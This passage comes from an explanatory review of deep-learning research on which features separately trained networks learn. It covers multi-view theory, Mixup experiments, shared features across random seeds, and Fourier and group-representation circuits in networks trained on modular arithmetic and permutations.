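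Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for multiple views inside a trained ResNet. They used one of its intermediate layers as the input for eight new networks, giving each a different eighth of the layer's channels. In one ResNet-28-2 version, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They call this strong evidence that the data has multiple views.

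The ensemble result is limited evidence of redundancy, because the eight networks together still had every channel. In a second version of the test, all eight received the same reduced input, made by averaging the channels in groups of eight. The ensemble then fell to 72.9%, losing nearly as much as single networks did. A single network can reach 69% with an eighth of the channels, which is better evidence and suggests a lot of redundancy.

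More directly, heat maps show ten ResNet-34 networks relying on different parts of the same car photographs. But a few heat maps don't show that each network learned one view and missed another. Ensembles can also help whenever networks make partly independent mistakes, whatever causes those mistakes.

### Adding a second feature on purpose

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, point out that testing the theory directly on ordinary images is hard because it requires defining the features first, so they added a known second feature. They attached to each training image a random image from a second category that was fixed for each label. For example, every cat might come with a truck. They also randomly varied the relative brightness of the two images. During testing they left the attached part blank, so a network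 that had relied on the trucks would do badly on cats.

With standard training, a ResNet-18 misclassified 27.8% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportions, reduced these error rates to 18.5% and 53.4%. Midpoint Mixup, which always blends the examples half and half, gave 22.3% and 53.6%.

They also proved, for data much like Allen-Zhu and Li's, that standard training learns exactly one of the two features for nearly every class, while Midpoint Mixup learns both. The reason is easiest to see in their simplest data, where the strengths of the two features in an example always add up to 1. A network that uses both features equally therefore gives the correct class the same score every time, so it can rate every half-and-half blend as 50% one class and 50% the other, as Midpoint Mixup requires.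 A network that uses only one feature gives scores that vary with that feature's strength, so it gets many of the blends wrong.

If this carries over to real networks, chance selects between features only because standard training lets a network stop after learning one. The experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly. Mixup often improves accuracy on unmodified data too, so the lower errors don't prove that those networks learned more of the original features.

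### What twenty classifiers had in common

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, measured which features 20 separately trained classifiers shared. They found a more complicated pattern than each network learning one of two equally useful views. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, using random subsets of 45,000 of its 50,000 training images. If each network had its own subset, some of the differences between networks come from the data.

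They used each network's 50 main directions of variation, or principal components, in the layer that feeds the final classifier as its features. They correlated these across networks, much as Li, Yosinski and colleagues had done with units in 2015, and grouped features whose correlation was in the top tenth. The 1,000 features formed 680 groups, but would have formed only 50 if all the networks had learned the same 50 features. At least 360 of the 680 groups must contain only one feature, because with fewer such groups there would have to be more than 1,000 features in total.

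Comparing principal components one by one probably exaggerates the differences, because two networks can share a plane and still have principal components that point in different directions within it. The networks' leading components, which account for the most variation, matched well.

Jiang and colleagues found that a few features occur in many images, while many others are rare. More networks learned the features that occurred in more images. The multi-view theory can explain part of this, because a feature that is stronger in the data is more likely to be learned. But in the theory a class's features are roughly interchangeable, while the features Jiang and colleagues found differed in how common they were and how many networks learned them.

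The ensemble was also more confident about images that contained few features than about images that contained many. This seems to contradict the multi-view theory, under which images with all the views should be the easiest.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because they define features differently. In the theory, a view is by definition evidence for the correct class. Jiang and colleagues use principal components, most of which don't belong to any one class, and count a component as present if an image activates it strongly. An odd photograph that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog might activate many components and be hard to classify for that reason. So the finding doesn't show that cars with visible wheels and windows are harder to recognise than cars with only one of the two visible.

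Jiang and colleagues propose a model in which each network can learn only a limited number of features and learns them in proportion to how common they are. In one example with two classes, 70% of images contain 5 of their class's 20 common features, and the other 30% contain 10 of its 180 rare features. Each network learns 7 common and 3 rare features per class.

For a given class, two such networks share on average 2.45 common features (7 × 7 ÷ 20) but only 0.05 rare ones (3 × 3 ÷ 180). A network recognises at least one feature in 92% of the images with common features and in 16% of the others. If it guesses when it recognises none, its accuracy is 84%. The model thus produces networks that have the same expected accuracy and share some common features but almost no rare ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this pattern of learning rather than derive it from training.

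### Arithmetic, where the candidates can be listed

Researchers can list every feature that would help a small network do arithmetic and check which ones a given network uses, but nobody can list all the features that would help a network recognise a car.

Take addition modulo 7, where 3 + 6 = 2. The Fourier method places the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle and represents each number a by the cosine and sine of its angle, 2πka/7. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers wind around the circle. From the cosines and sines of two numbers, the network can calculate the cosine and sine of the sum of their angles. It then gives each possible answer c the score

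cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For 3 + 6, the scores are as follows.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but with a margin of only 0.38. Adding the two widens the margin to 1.60, because they give high scores to different wrong answers.

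In addition modulo 7, the three distinct frequencies, 1, 2 and 3, are exactly equally good (4, 5 and 6 repeat them in reverse). Because 7 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any of these frequencies into any other. For instance, relabelling each number as its double modulo 7 turns frequency 2 into frequency 1. The choice among them therefore has to come from the random starting weights or from which sums the training set happens to include.

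For addition modulo 113, a common test case, a network can use any of 56 frequencies. If it uses five, there are about 3.8 million possible sets. Two sets picked at random would have no frequency in common 61% of the time. Two networks with such sets would use the same method and give the same answers, but someone who matched their units would find almost no agreement.

### From addition to shuffling

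Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the Fourier method is a special case of a more general one. They trained networks to combine the elements of a finite group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form such a group, as do the numbers modulo 113 under addition.

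The general method uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b to their matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

The correct answer makes the product equal the identity matrix, which gives the largest trace. For addition, each frequency is a separate representation whose matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine used above.

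The shuffles of five objects have six useful basic representations. The simplest, called sign, is +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, so by itself it only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. Another, called standard, uses 4 × 4 matrices whose trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. It gives the correct answer a score of 4 and an answer that is off by one swap a score of 2. Adding the sign representation's score changes these to 5 and 1, and the highest-scoring wrong answer then gets 2.

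The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used only the sign and standard representations. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss on new examples by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The network learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard representation after about 50,000.

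Chughtai and colleagues then varied the mathematical group, the architecture and the seed. They found that the networks all used the same general method but differed considerably in which representations they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. They call this weak universality, meaning that the same family of possible solutions recurs but the choice within it is somewhat arbitrary. They regard their results as compelling evidence against strong universality, which holds that every network learns the same features and circuits. They conclude that interpreting a single network is not enough.

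These representations have matrices of different sizes and differ in how well they separate the answers, so they are not interchangeable the way the frequencies in modular addition are. Which ones a network learns still varies with the seed, so chance can affect the choice between features that aren't exactly equivalent.

### Disputes about what recurs

Researchers disagree about whether these networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) analysed networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects. They concluded that the units instead sort shuffles into blocks called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place.

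The two accounts are hard to distinguish using correlations. If a unit detects whether a shuffle moves the first object to third place, its activations consist only of a constant plus a part from the standard representation. A network built from such units would therefore appear to use the standard representation under either account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two earlier explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They tested their combined explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof of a network's accuracy. For shuffles of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They could not get useful guarantees from either earlier explanation alone. The other 55% of networks have no such guarantee, so what recurs from seed to seed remains partly open even on this task.

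A similar dispute concerns modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, describes two ways to use the same circles. The clock method adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their cosines and sines. The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. If their angles are α and β, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, at a distance from the centre of

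|cos((α − β)/2)|

On an ordinary clock face, 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°. Their midpoint is at 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A pizza network needs other frequencies for such pairs, and its confidence, unlike a clock network's, depends on the difference between the inputs.

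The table for 3 + 6 illustrates the approximate Chinese remainder theorem that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found to underlie both methods. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. Each frequency works like an approximate remainder that rules out some answers, and a few together leave only one. The number of frequencies a network needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

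Networks that fit this shared description still use different frequencies depending on the seed, so someone who wants to edit a particular network would need to know which frequencies it uses.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied that choice in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. They found that a network trained on modular addition starts with weak traces of many frequencies, which compete until only a few survive. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal and a larger initial gradient were more likely to survive. The multi-view theory describes much the same pattern, and here researchers could observe it directly. A starting advantage did not guarantee survival, though, and Ding and colleagues describe the competition with linear equations rather than the accelerating growth in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof.

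### Which predictions carry over to larger networks

The best-supported prediction is that features common in the data recur more often across seeds. Jiang and colleagues found this in ResNet-18, and frequently active SAE latents in GPT-2 also tended to reappear. But common features usually reduce the loss more, so these results would make sense even without competition.

The theory also predicts that small differences at the start can have large effects. In experiments, changing a single weight at the start of training could indeed send a ResNet-20 to a different basin. But the experiments measured errors and activations, and did not identify a feature that prevailed in only one of the two copies.

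A stronger test would be to use a network's starting weights to predict which of the competing features it will learn. Ding and colleagues came close to this for modular addition. None of the studies described here has done it for ordinary photographs or text, which would require knowing the competing features in advance. Training on images with a second image attached, as Chidambaram and colleagues did, would be a good way to try it.

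The theorems also don't cover the effect of data order, because they assume that every training step uses the whole dataset. In practice, changing only the order can make image classifiers differ about as much as changing the starting weights. Random batches could plausibly decide which of several closely matched features a network learns.

The argument applies less clearly to language-model pretraining, because it relies on 1 − p becoming tiny once a network has learned one sufficient feature. A language model can rarely be certain of the next token, so a second feature may continue to reduce the loss, and two runs might eventually learn both features. That would fit the slow reconvergence of the larger Pythia models, although other explanations are possible.

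Fine-tuning on MNLI looks more like the multi-view setting, because word matching gives the right answer so often that a model using it gets little further gradient for learning grammar. But the theory offers an analogy for the BERT results rather than an explanation, because the HANS heuristics and real grammatical rules do not work equally well on MNLI, and every BERT run started with the same pretrained features, whereas the theory starts from random weights.

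The two lines of work also suggest different effects of network size. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, adding units within the permitted range doesn't help a network learn the second feature, because the gradient for that feature still disappears. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived when they gave the network a larger embedding, the list of numbers that represents each input. As models grow, those trained from different seeds should have more features in common if they behave like Ding and colleagues' networks, but will continue to learn different features if they behave like the networks in the theorem.
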